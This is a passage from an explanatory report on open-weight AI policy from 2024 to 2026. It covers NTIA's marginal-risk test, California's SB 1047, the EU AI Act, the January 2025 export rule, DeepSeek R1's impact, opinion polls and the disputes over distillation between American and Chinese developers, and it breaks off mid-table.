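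### Judging a release by its marginal risk

In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), officials counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than it would be if the developer kept the model closed.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
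3. The risk comes from future models and goes beyond what people can do with weights they can already download.

The third condition arises because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models that developers have not yet released.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on timing. Suppose a company wants to publish a model that helps novices break into computer networks, and novices with access to it would carry out 300 successful attacks a year.

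| What novices can already use | Attacks a year without the release | Attacks a year with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and hacking manuals | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| The same, plus a similar closed model whose developer blocks most abuse | 140 | 300 | 160 |
| The same, plus a similar open-weight model | 290 | 300 | 10 |

The company's model is identical in all three cases, but publishing it first adds 200 attacks a year, while waiting until a rival has published a similar model adds 10. OpenAI had reasoned this way about GPT-2 in 2019.

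NTIA applied the same marginal test to benefits, which also shrink when a similar model is already available. Students and security staff gain little from a second such model, so low marginal risk alone is not a reason to publish its weights.

Real estimates are much less certain than the figures in the table. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere complained in early 2024 that few studies of AI misuse compared a model with tools people already had. NTIA found that most research covered models that were already public, so it provided little evidence about future ones.

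### When small steps add up

Critics object that a series of small increases can each pass this test and still add up to a large one. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the number of attacks by no more than 5%. Starting from 100 attacks a year, fifteen releases that each added the full 5% would bring the total to 100 × 1.05¹⁵, or about 208, even though the government would have refused a single release that doubled the number of attacks.

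Defenders of the test can reply that blocking the fifteenth release would prevent only about 10 attacks a year, because the first fourteen models would still be online. This is a good answer for a company deciding about one model, but a weaker one for a government, whose rule covers the whole series and could have stopped the increase early. However, a government controls only its own developers, and NTIA pointed out that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models let their developers publish them.

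Another approach is to keep the baseline fixed, for example by always comparing new models with what people could do before any of them existed. A fixed baseline shows how much danger has built up, which helps a government decide when to act or how much to spend on defences. But it would count all 108 extra attacks against the fifteenth release, when blocking that release would prevent 10.

The increases in risk may also be smaller than critics fear, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. NTIA listed this among the benefits of open weights but could not determine whether attackers or defenders gained more. It also warned that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another. It did not decide how much total risk would be too much, leaving that to later work on thresholds.

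### Who answered NTIA

In a February request for comment, NTIA (2024) asked what "widely available" should mean, how long open models take to match closed ones, how the risks and benefits of published weights compare with those of closed models, and what the government should do. The agency received 332 comments.

Most of the comments supported open models. Dean Ball, a policy writer, gave them all to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model, and also tried Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in batches. According to Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, both models estimated that about 80% of the comments broadly favoured openness. Ball did not check the estimates by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70%. He was not a neutral reader, since he had submitted a comment and had just published an article against California's bill.

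His account of who took which side is more useful than the percentage. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress all supported open models. Almost all the organisations that wanted bans or severe restrictions were non-profits concerned with AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions, although they kept their own best models closed.

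Many of the supporters still thought developers should keep their most capable models closed at first and publish them, or similar ones, after a delay. The 80% therefore includes people who would object if a developer published its best model on the first day. Ball believed the market already produced this delay, since open models took about 12 to 18 months to catch up.

### Why comments are not a poll

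Pollsters try to find respondents who resemble the whole population, but commenters volunteer, and they usually have a professional or financial interest in the outcome. Technology companies were over-represented among the businesses that wrote to NTIA. Counting comments also gives one student's the same weight as the Chamber of Commerce's.

In the AI Policy Institute's September 2023 poll, 23% of voters supported open-sourcing powerful models and 47% opposed it. The poll and the comments to NTIA could both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. If supporters were eight times as likely as opponents to write to NTIA, the comments would split 184 to 47, or 80% in favour. An eightfold difference is plausible, because a start-up that builds on open models stands to lose its product, while a voter who is uneasy about them has little reason to read a government notice.

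Agencies have good reason not to count comments as votes, because they are asking for arguments and evidence, and one careful technical comment can be more useful to them than a hundred endorsements. The comments do show which organisations were ready to oppose a restriction. In the disputes over video recorders and encryption, organised groups like these influenced the outcome more than the general public did.

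### The decision to monitor

On 30 July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict published weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

The agency had weighed restricting weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from terrorists and slow down rival countries, but they would hamper outside safety research and could drive investment abroad. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, much as Daniel Bernstein had argued about encryption code.

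NTIA described a monitoring process in which officials would collect evidence about risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. The evidence would include how far open models lag behind closed ones.

NTIA admitted that evidence of danger might appear only after a dangerous model was public, too late for a restriction to help. As a partial solution, it proposed using the best closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably reach similar abilities within months or years. This works only if officials test the closed models promptly and can act before the open ones catch up.

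The executive order had also limited the inquiry to large models. NTIA noted that people were already using open models far smaller than those the order covered to make sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults. A restriction on large models would not have addressed this harm.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that neither the model nor versions derived from it caused "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure that did $500 million in damage.

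Two of the bill's duties caused trouble for developers who published weights, though it did not ban publication. The first required developers to be able to shut down their models. Early wording seemed to cover copies that other people held, which no publisher could switch off. Wiener amended the bill so that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

Lawmakers left the second difficulty, responsibility for modified versions, in place. If someone else fine-tuned a covered model, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified version unless the other party had spent at least $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the fine-tuning. If a criminal had spent a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards from a published model, a court could have asked whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent that.

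Meta and many start-ups opposed the bill. Critics said that no developer can foresee every modification and that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from publishing large models. Supporters replied that the removal of safeguards is predictable and that the developer is the last party able to prevent it. The critics were right that the duty was heavier for developers that publish weights, because those that keep their weights private can watch for misuse and close accounts. But the duty of "reasonable care" did not make developers liable for every harm. A company that tested its model without safeguards and found no serious danger would have had a strong defence.

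SB 1047 also handled marginal risk differently from NTIA. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find without using a covered model. The release of other covered models did not change this baseline, so a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to another of the same size that was already online.

The AI Policy Institute, which supported California's SB 1047, reported large majorities for the bill in its polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, warned respondents of fines on small start-ups in its poll question and reported more voters against the bill than for it. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A narrower law that he signed a year later requires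 large developers to publish their safety plans, but does not require them to be able to shut their models down.

### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they have a use that it bans, classes as high-risk or requires companies to disclose, such as a chatbot.

A separate exemption covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers normally have to give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on their models. They are exempt if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

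The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not it has published the weights. The developer can argue to the European Commission that its model does not pose this risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the limit. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which put it above the European limit but below California's.

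The Commission's July 2025 guidelines defined the exemption more narrowly than many developers define "open". A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires companies with many users to ask permission. The Llama 2 licence has the last of these restrictions, so it would not qualify.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act let the Commission start fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses without changing the open-source exemption or the 10²⁵ limit.

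### The American export rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on model weights. Companies could answer four questions to find out whether they needed a licence to send weights abroad.

1. **Did training take at least 10²⁶ operations?** If not, it needed no licence. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting the training data did not. Officials reasoned that smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would be ineffective.
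2. **Had the developer published the weights?** If so, no licence was necessary, however large the model was.
3. **Was the closed model less powerful than the strongest published one?** If so, it was exempt too.
4. **Where were the weights going?** Officials would normally approve exports to 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refuse them elsewhere. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could use an exception for most other destinations if they met security conditions.

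The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or API. A customer in India could still send questions to a controlled American model.

The bureau's explanation of the rule compares models by how "powerful" they are. The control, however, is based on the number of operations used in training, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The bureau regarded operations as a reasonable stand-in for performance. A closed model needed a licence only if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations and at least as many as the largest published model.

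The table shows how the rule would treat two closed models, one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and the other with 3 × 10²⁶, as larger models became public.

| Largest published model | Limit for closed models | Closed model, 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Closed model, 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | No licence | Licence needed |
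| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | No licence | No licence |

The first row roughly matches the situation in January 2025. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations, so the clause exempted nothing yet. After that, any developer, including a Chinese company that the controls were meant to hold back, could have raised the limit by publishing a larger model.

Officials defended the clause with an argument about marginal risk. If everyone could download a stronger model, they wrote, hostile groups would "have no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one. The same reasoning underlies foreign availability, an argument the 1996 encryption order had barred exporters from using. The 2025 rule included this reasoning, so exporters would not have had to prove anything about foreign products. But the limit would also have risen with each release of a larger downloadable model, as critics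 of marginal-risk arguments fear.

The number of training operations could be a misleading measure of a model's ability. The bureau said that closed developers had found ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A published model trained inefficiently with 5 × 10²⁶ operations might be weaker than a closed one trained with 3 × 10²⁶, yet its release would still have freed the stronger model from control. An open model that matched the best closed ones with much less computing would not have changed the limit.

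The rule had a separate limit for models that companies built by further training published ones. According to ArentFox Schiff, such a model stayed exempt unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If training the most advanced open model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could have used up to 5 × 10²⁵ more on its own version and stayed exempt.

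Because the rule excluded published weights, a company might need a licence to send a closed model to one firm in Brazil but could post the same weights online for everyone without one. Officials judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now, since small research groups and businesses such as translation services relied on open models, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. They also promised to keep watching the risks, as NTIA had recommended. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and said it would withdraw it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

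### What newspaper readers learned about open models

Many more voters saw newspaper stories about "open" AI than read export rules. *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, by Paris, Guo and Moon, covers 223 articles that discussed open models between January 2020 and March 2025. The articles appeared in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, USA Today, France's Le Monde and the English-language China Daily.

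Of the articles, 66% mentioned benefits to society, 32% mentioned risks to society, and 26% mentioned benefits to the companies that publish models. China Daily, which is not independent of the Chinese state, supplied 54 of the articles and was consistently positive, so the gap between benefits and risks was probably smaller in the American and French papers. The main subject was a company or its new model in 94 articles, and security or safety in 25.

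Readers would have had trouble learning what developers were publishing. Of the 156 articles in English, 146 used the term "open source" and only four used "open weight". The researchers found 92 definitions of openness, of which 35 mentioned source code and six mentioned weights. Some articles called the first Llama open source, although Meta had given it only to approved researchers. One described DeepSeek's phone app as completely open source, though the Chinese company had published its model but not the app's code.

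These mistakes affect how to read polls. Someone who has learned from a newspaper that an open model is one with public code may support openness because they believe experts can inspect how the model works. Published weights allow much less inspection, because they are billions of numbers with no explanation attached. Paris and colleagues also found that articles tended to present openness as an either-or choice and rarely mentioned that developers can open some parts of a model and not others.

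The study measured newspaper coverage, not readers' opinions. Newspapers mentioned benefits about twice as often as risks, while voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll opposed open-sourcing powerful models by two to one. Coverage had hardly begun when the poll took place, with only 16 of the 223 articles published before June 2023, three months before the poll, so most respondents had probably read little or nothing about the subject.

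## DeepSeek and the turn toward open models, 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. A week earlier the Commerce Department had exempted published weights from its new export rule, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. R1 nearly closed that gap. Over the following months governments kept DeepSeek's app off official devices, while the White House and OpenAI both endorsed publishing weights.

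### How close R1 came

OpenAI had introduced this kind of reasoning model with o1-preview in September 2024 and released the full o1 in December, without publishing the weights of either. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed about as well as o1. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and invited developers to train other models on R1's answers. Meta's Llama 2 licence had forbidden developers to do this with Llama 2's answers. DeepSeek charged API customers $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of text) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's.

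DeepSeek also published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company gave an existing language model problems whose answers a program could check. The model tried each problem 16 times, the program scored the attempts, and training made the above-average attempts more likely. With this training alone, a trial version's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself, which had further training to make its answers more readable and helpful, scored 79.8%.

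Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many such tests into one index. R1 scored 138.0 on it, above o1-preview (134.6), a closed model that was four months old, and slightly below o1 (140.6), a closed model that was about six weeks old.

Two months before R1, Time had reported Epoch AI's finding that open models were about a year behind closed ones. The later figure of a few months comes from a different measure, so the gap did not really shrink that much in between. The November report counted the 16 months Meta's Llama 3.1 took to match the first GPT-4. On the later index, Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model of summer 2024, and open models have trailed by 3.5 months on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). R1 looks like a leap on the first measure but fairly normal on the second.

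R1 did worse on some tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither R1 nor its improved version of May 2025 caught up with o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

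R1 also exposed a weakness in the January export rule, which classified models by the number of operations used to train them. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the rule's lowest threshold, so R1 could not raise the limit for closed models, however capable it was.

### Downloading the app and downloading the weights

Most people met R1 through DeepSeek's free phone app, which appeared around 10 January and drew little notice at first. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated on 24 January that people had downloaded it just over a million times. Three days later it topped the American App Store. Lee (2025) reported in *MMM*, a post for the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, that the app passed 23 million downloads within 19 days of launch, more than twice as many as ChatGPT's app in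 the same period. If both firms' estimates are right, the great majority of those downloads came in less than a week.

The comparison makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because ChatGPT began as a website and its app came out six months later, only on iPhones and in one country. The American figure was also modest, at about two million downloads, equivalent to fewer than 1% of adults.

The weights spread separately from the app. By September 2025 R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One company's servers can download the same files many times, so this is not a count of people. Other companies then changed what they published. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that the Chinese search company Baidu went from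 no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. In November 2025 an American start-up, Deep Cogito, released a fine-tuned DeepSeek model that Hugging Face called the leading American open-weight model.

The app and the weights carry different risks for users. The app sends conversations to DeepSeek, which stored them in China, according to its privacy policy. A copy of the weights on a company's own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek, but it also lacks DeepSeek's protections. Guo and colleagues rated R1's own safety as moderate and said it became much better when they combined the model with a separate risk control system, which does not come with the weights.

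### Two reactions at once

Governments acted against the app within days. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block at the end of January because of concerns about user data. Fortune (2025) reported that Taiwan, Australia and South Korea all barred DeepSeek from government systems in the first week of February. GZERO Media reported that South Korea then stopped all new downloads. In the United States, Texas was the first state to ban it from official devices, and GovInsider's *Australia latest to ban usage of DeepSeek in government devices* lists the Navy, the Pentagon and NASA among the federal bodies that did the same. According to The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025), a bill to extend the ban to every federal device was pending in Congress by March.

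These orders resembled the earlier TikTok bans on official phones, and officials gave the same reason, that a Chinese company would hold the data. That reason doesn't apply to weights run on a local machine. Only a few proposals went further. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* describes a Senate bill to ban American trade with China in AI technology, including imports, which could have covered downloading R1. Congress had passed none of these bills when BGR wrote.

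| 2025 | Limits on DeepSeek's app | Moves toward open weights |
|---|---|---|
| January | Italy orders a block; Texas bars it from state devices | Sam Altman says OpenAI has been wrong about openness |
| February | Taiwan, Australia and South Korea bar it from government systems | |
| March | More US states and agencies have bans | OpenAI announces plans for an open-weight model |
| May | | The Commerce Department drops the January export rule |
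| July | The Czech Republic bars it from government systems | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| August | | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss |

The May entry fits the right-hand column less well than it seems to. The Commerce Department argued that the January rule burdened American companies and offended many friendly countries by treating them as second-class. Neither complaint concerned open models. The rule had exempted published weights, so withdrawing it changed nothing for companies that wanted to publish them.

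The AI Action Plan of July shifted federal policy toward encouraging open models. The White House argued that start-ups can build on these models without depending on a closed provider, and that the models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models but called on the government to create a supportive environment for open ones. It also proposed that NTIA, which a year earlier had advised officials only to monitor published weights, help smaller businesses adopt open models.

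### OpenAI publishes weights again

On 31 January, eleven days after the R1 release, Altman answered questions from the public on Reddit. Asked whether OpenAI would publish weights, he said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. By then, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying from its models.

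In July, OpenAI postponed its open-weight release to run more safety tests. On 5 August it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Before publishing its open models, OpenAI tested them by fine-tuning one as a criminal might, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The altered version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI judged that it did not advance the frontier much. This was a marginal-risk argument, and because the existing open models were largely Chinese, DeepSeek's among them, each Chinese release since January had made it easier for OpenAI to publish.

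Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and kept it closed, as it still did with its best models. Its position was now close to that of many commenters who told NTIA in 2024 that they supported open models but wanted developers to hold back the most capable ones at first.

### Three polls about China and AI

Three American surveys from the first half of 2025 bear on these events, and none of them asked whether developers should publish weights.

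The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,228 people online from 19 to 21 January, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Respondents read that some people wanted Congress to make it illegal to export powerful models to China and other potential adversaries. They then read arguments from both sides, including a warning that such controls would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source AI. The ban was supported by 63% and opposed by 15%, with 23% unsure. Support was similar among Democrats (62%) and Republicans (66%).

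Most interviews for this poll took place before DeepSeek was in the news, so it could have served as a baseline for measuring R1's effect on opinion if someone had repeated the question in February. The poll is weaker evidence about open weights, because a person can want to stop an American company from selling a model to Beijing without having considered whether posting it online for everyone is also an export. American officials had said that posting encryption software and gun designs online was an export, but few respondents would have known that.

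After DeepSeek became famous, Morning Consult interviewed 2,076 registered voters from 13 to 15 February for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 47% said that China's advances in AI threatened national security, 30% worried more about the American economy, and 23% were not concerned. The question opened with a statement that China's latest models were on a par with American ones, and its options were two worried answers and one unworried answer, with no "don't know". Another question in the survey let people grade their concern about security, and 46% were very concerned, 28% somewhat, 12% slightly and 7% not at all.

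About 72% of these voters agreed that the United States should restrict chip sales to China, including 40% who strongly agreed. Only 10% disagreed, but the question included the claims that China depended on American-designed chips and that restrictions would prevent it from developing advanced AI. Many experts doubt the second claim, and DeepSeek trained R1 while export controls on chips were already in force.

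About 43% of the voters in the survey had heard of DeepSeek, based on adding up the groups that Morning Consult counted. In Verasight's June 2026 poll of all adults, 31% had. The samples and questions differ, so the lower figure may not mean that Americans forgot DeepSeek, but neither poll suggests that the company became a household name.

In spring 2025, RAND, a research institute, asked a representative panel of 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% answered 6 or higher and 37% answered 10. Ratings of concern about China leading were almost the same. Respondents did not have to weigh leadership against anything else, which makes it easier to favour.

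After allowing for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who said they knew AI applications well cared more about American leadership than other people did, but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that familiarity makes people value the technology's opportunities. It could equally be that people who expect a lot from AI both learn more about it and want their country to lead.

RAND also noted Americans' strong appetite for Chinese technology, citing DeepSeek's place at the top of the app stores. Fewer than 1% of adults downloaded the app in its first weeks, so most of those who worried about China had probably never used it, and the two findings do not conflict.

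### What bond traders did

Investors reacted to R1 before most voters had an opinion of it. On 27 January, a week after the release, the chip designer Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, apparently because investors feared companies would need fewer chips. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University, looks for a broader pattern in interest rates on US government bonds.

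Economists expect long-term interest rates to rise if people foresee either great wealth or catastrophe, because both make saving less worthwhile. Earlier research had found that rates fell around the release of leading models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open models, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He measured how rates moved relative to trend from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after.

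The rate on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed model releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. The gap was statistically strong, but the rise around open releases was less certain and, in some tests, hard to distinguish from the trend. The gap did not depend on how good the models were or whether the open ones came from China.

There were so many releases that their effects are hard to separate. The 47 windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, roughly twice the number of trading days in the period, so a typical day falls in about two windows. Björkegren separates the effects by assuming that they add together. His conclusion also depends on companies not having timed open and closed releases differently in relation to other economic news.

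Even if the pattern is real, it is weak evidence about whether investors approve of open models, and better evidence that they think openness matters. Hope for faster growth, fear of disaster, and borrowing by thousands of firms to build their own systems on free models would all push interest rates in the same direction.

### What moved official policy

The change of president best explains the end of the export rule. Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and he repealed it on the day R1 came out, too early for the model to have influenced him. He had less to reverse on open weights, because Biden's officials had twice declined to restrict them, in NTIA's report and in the January rule. The new administration went beyond tolerating published weights to encouraging them, which a general dislike of regulation does not require.

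Once anyone could download R1, forbidding an American company to publish a similar model would have protected very little. That is a reason to leave companies alone, but it does not require the government to promote open models. By Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 had already matched the best closed models in mid-2024, and Biden's officials spent the next six months monitoring the issue.

Rivalry with China probably did the most to turn the US government's tolerance of open models into encouragement, and it could do so because R1 had spread so widely. If people around the world are going to build on free models, a government may prefer that those models come from its own country. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry a week after the release, and the Action Plan discussed open models as part of a race for global dominance. It also called for officials to check Chinese models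 for censorship. These stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, since any company that wanted lighter rules had learned to mention China.

Public opinion is a poor explanation for the shift in policy. Most voters in the AIPI and ARI polls wanted to keep powerful models and chips from China, yet in July the administration said it would let Nvidia resume selling China a chip whose export it had blocked in April.

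Dated drafts of the Action Plan would help separate these explanations. If officials wrote the passage on open weights before late January 2025, R1 did not cause it. Other governments offer a comparison because they saw the same spread of capabilities but did not answer to a new American president. The European Union left its open-source exemption unchanged, which is slight evidence against spread as a cause, though the exemption already covered most open models, so there was little to loosen. If an ally such as France released a very strong open model and Washington showed the same enthusiasm for it, that would suggest spread mattered more than rivalry.

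Washington's treatment of Chinese weights would reveal even more about the motives behind its policy. Officials who believe the spread of models has made control pointless have no reason to restrict either country's models, while those who care mainly about rivalry with China would promote American weights and try to keep Chinese ones out.

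## Copying a model from its answers: the distillation dispute, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek invited other developers to train models on R1's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to train competing models this way, and all three accused Chinese companies of doing it anyway. A company can keep its weights secret and still lose part of its lead, because competitors can train on the answers it sells.

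### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a student model learns from answers written by a teacher model, in the same way that models train on human text. For each fragment of the teacher's answer, a program takes the probability the student gave that fragment and calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability. If the teacher wrote "seven" and the student had given "seven" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The program then adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. If it rises to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7.

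A developer that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities behind its answers. If the teacher gave "seven" 60%, "eight" 30% and "nine" 10%, the student can learn all three numbers from a single example, and so learn that "eight" was a reasonable alternative. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose, and needs many more answers to learn as much. Asking the same question 100 times would establish the 60% only to within about ten points (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100)).

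Developers distil their own models mainly to save money. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The developer pays for the distillation once and saves on every request. A strong model can also grade a student model's attempts. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a program could check. No simple program can tell whether an essay is good, but a strong model can at least give it a score.

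### OpenAI's complaint and DeepSeek's reply

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this but published none. According to the legal website Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had already noticed in 2024 that people they linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI first raised its concerns privately. Taipei Times (2026) reported that in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories.

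DeepSeek had replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged indirect exposure, because R1's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes their statement that they had not included this material intentionally.

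Two outside researchers found DeepSeek's reply plausible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had peer-reviewed the paper, could not be certain, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek has not published the training data that would settle the matter.

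### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader and to write answers on political topics that Chinese censors would accept. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

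Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies "with high confidence" based on its own records, which outsiders cannot examine. It also competes with those companies. Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models gained. If each exchange averaged 1,000 fragments of text, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its base model. But a small amount of good material late in training can matter a great deal, and DeepSeek used only a few thousand examples to make R1's reasoning readable.

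Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and rumours soon spread that it was a copy of Claude. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was distilled from an existing model and credited its improvement to Moonshot's own designs (李 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

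The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). His claim and Ball's concession could both be true, because a company can invent a better design and also train it partly on a rival's answers. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers interviewed by the South China Morning Post objected that officials had shown no evidence. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from his company's systems.

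China's government also rejected the accusation. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), said that Washington had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably meaning that this left little time for copying. The interval is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying can start soon after a release. Anthropic had reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. Still, a model as large as K3 could have used a very new model's answers only in the last stages of its training.

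On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies considered distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. They named R1 among the models that DeepSeek had trained this way, and Grok 4 among the models whose answers were used. Grok 4 came out six months after R1, so it could only have been used to train later models.

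The best evidence that distillation mattered came in November, after American developers had made it harder. Z.AI missed its planned release of a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That explanation comes from one anonymous source, and new American limits on Chinese access to computing threatened to delay the model further. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week that it said matched models about three times the size.

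The delay is also relevant to the argument that American controls achieve little because Chinese models are available as substitutes. That argument is weaker if Chinese models depend on continued access to American ones, since cutting off that access could make the controls more effective, but it stands if Chinese developers can do nearly as well without it.

### What the law protects

No American law was written with distillation in mind. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, goes through the four that come closest.

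| Law | How it could help the developer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Customers accept terms that forbid training rival models | Someone who buys the answers from a customer has accepted nothing |
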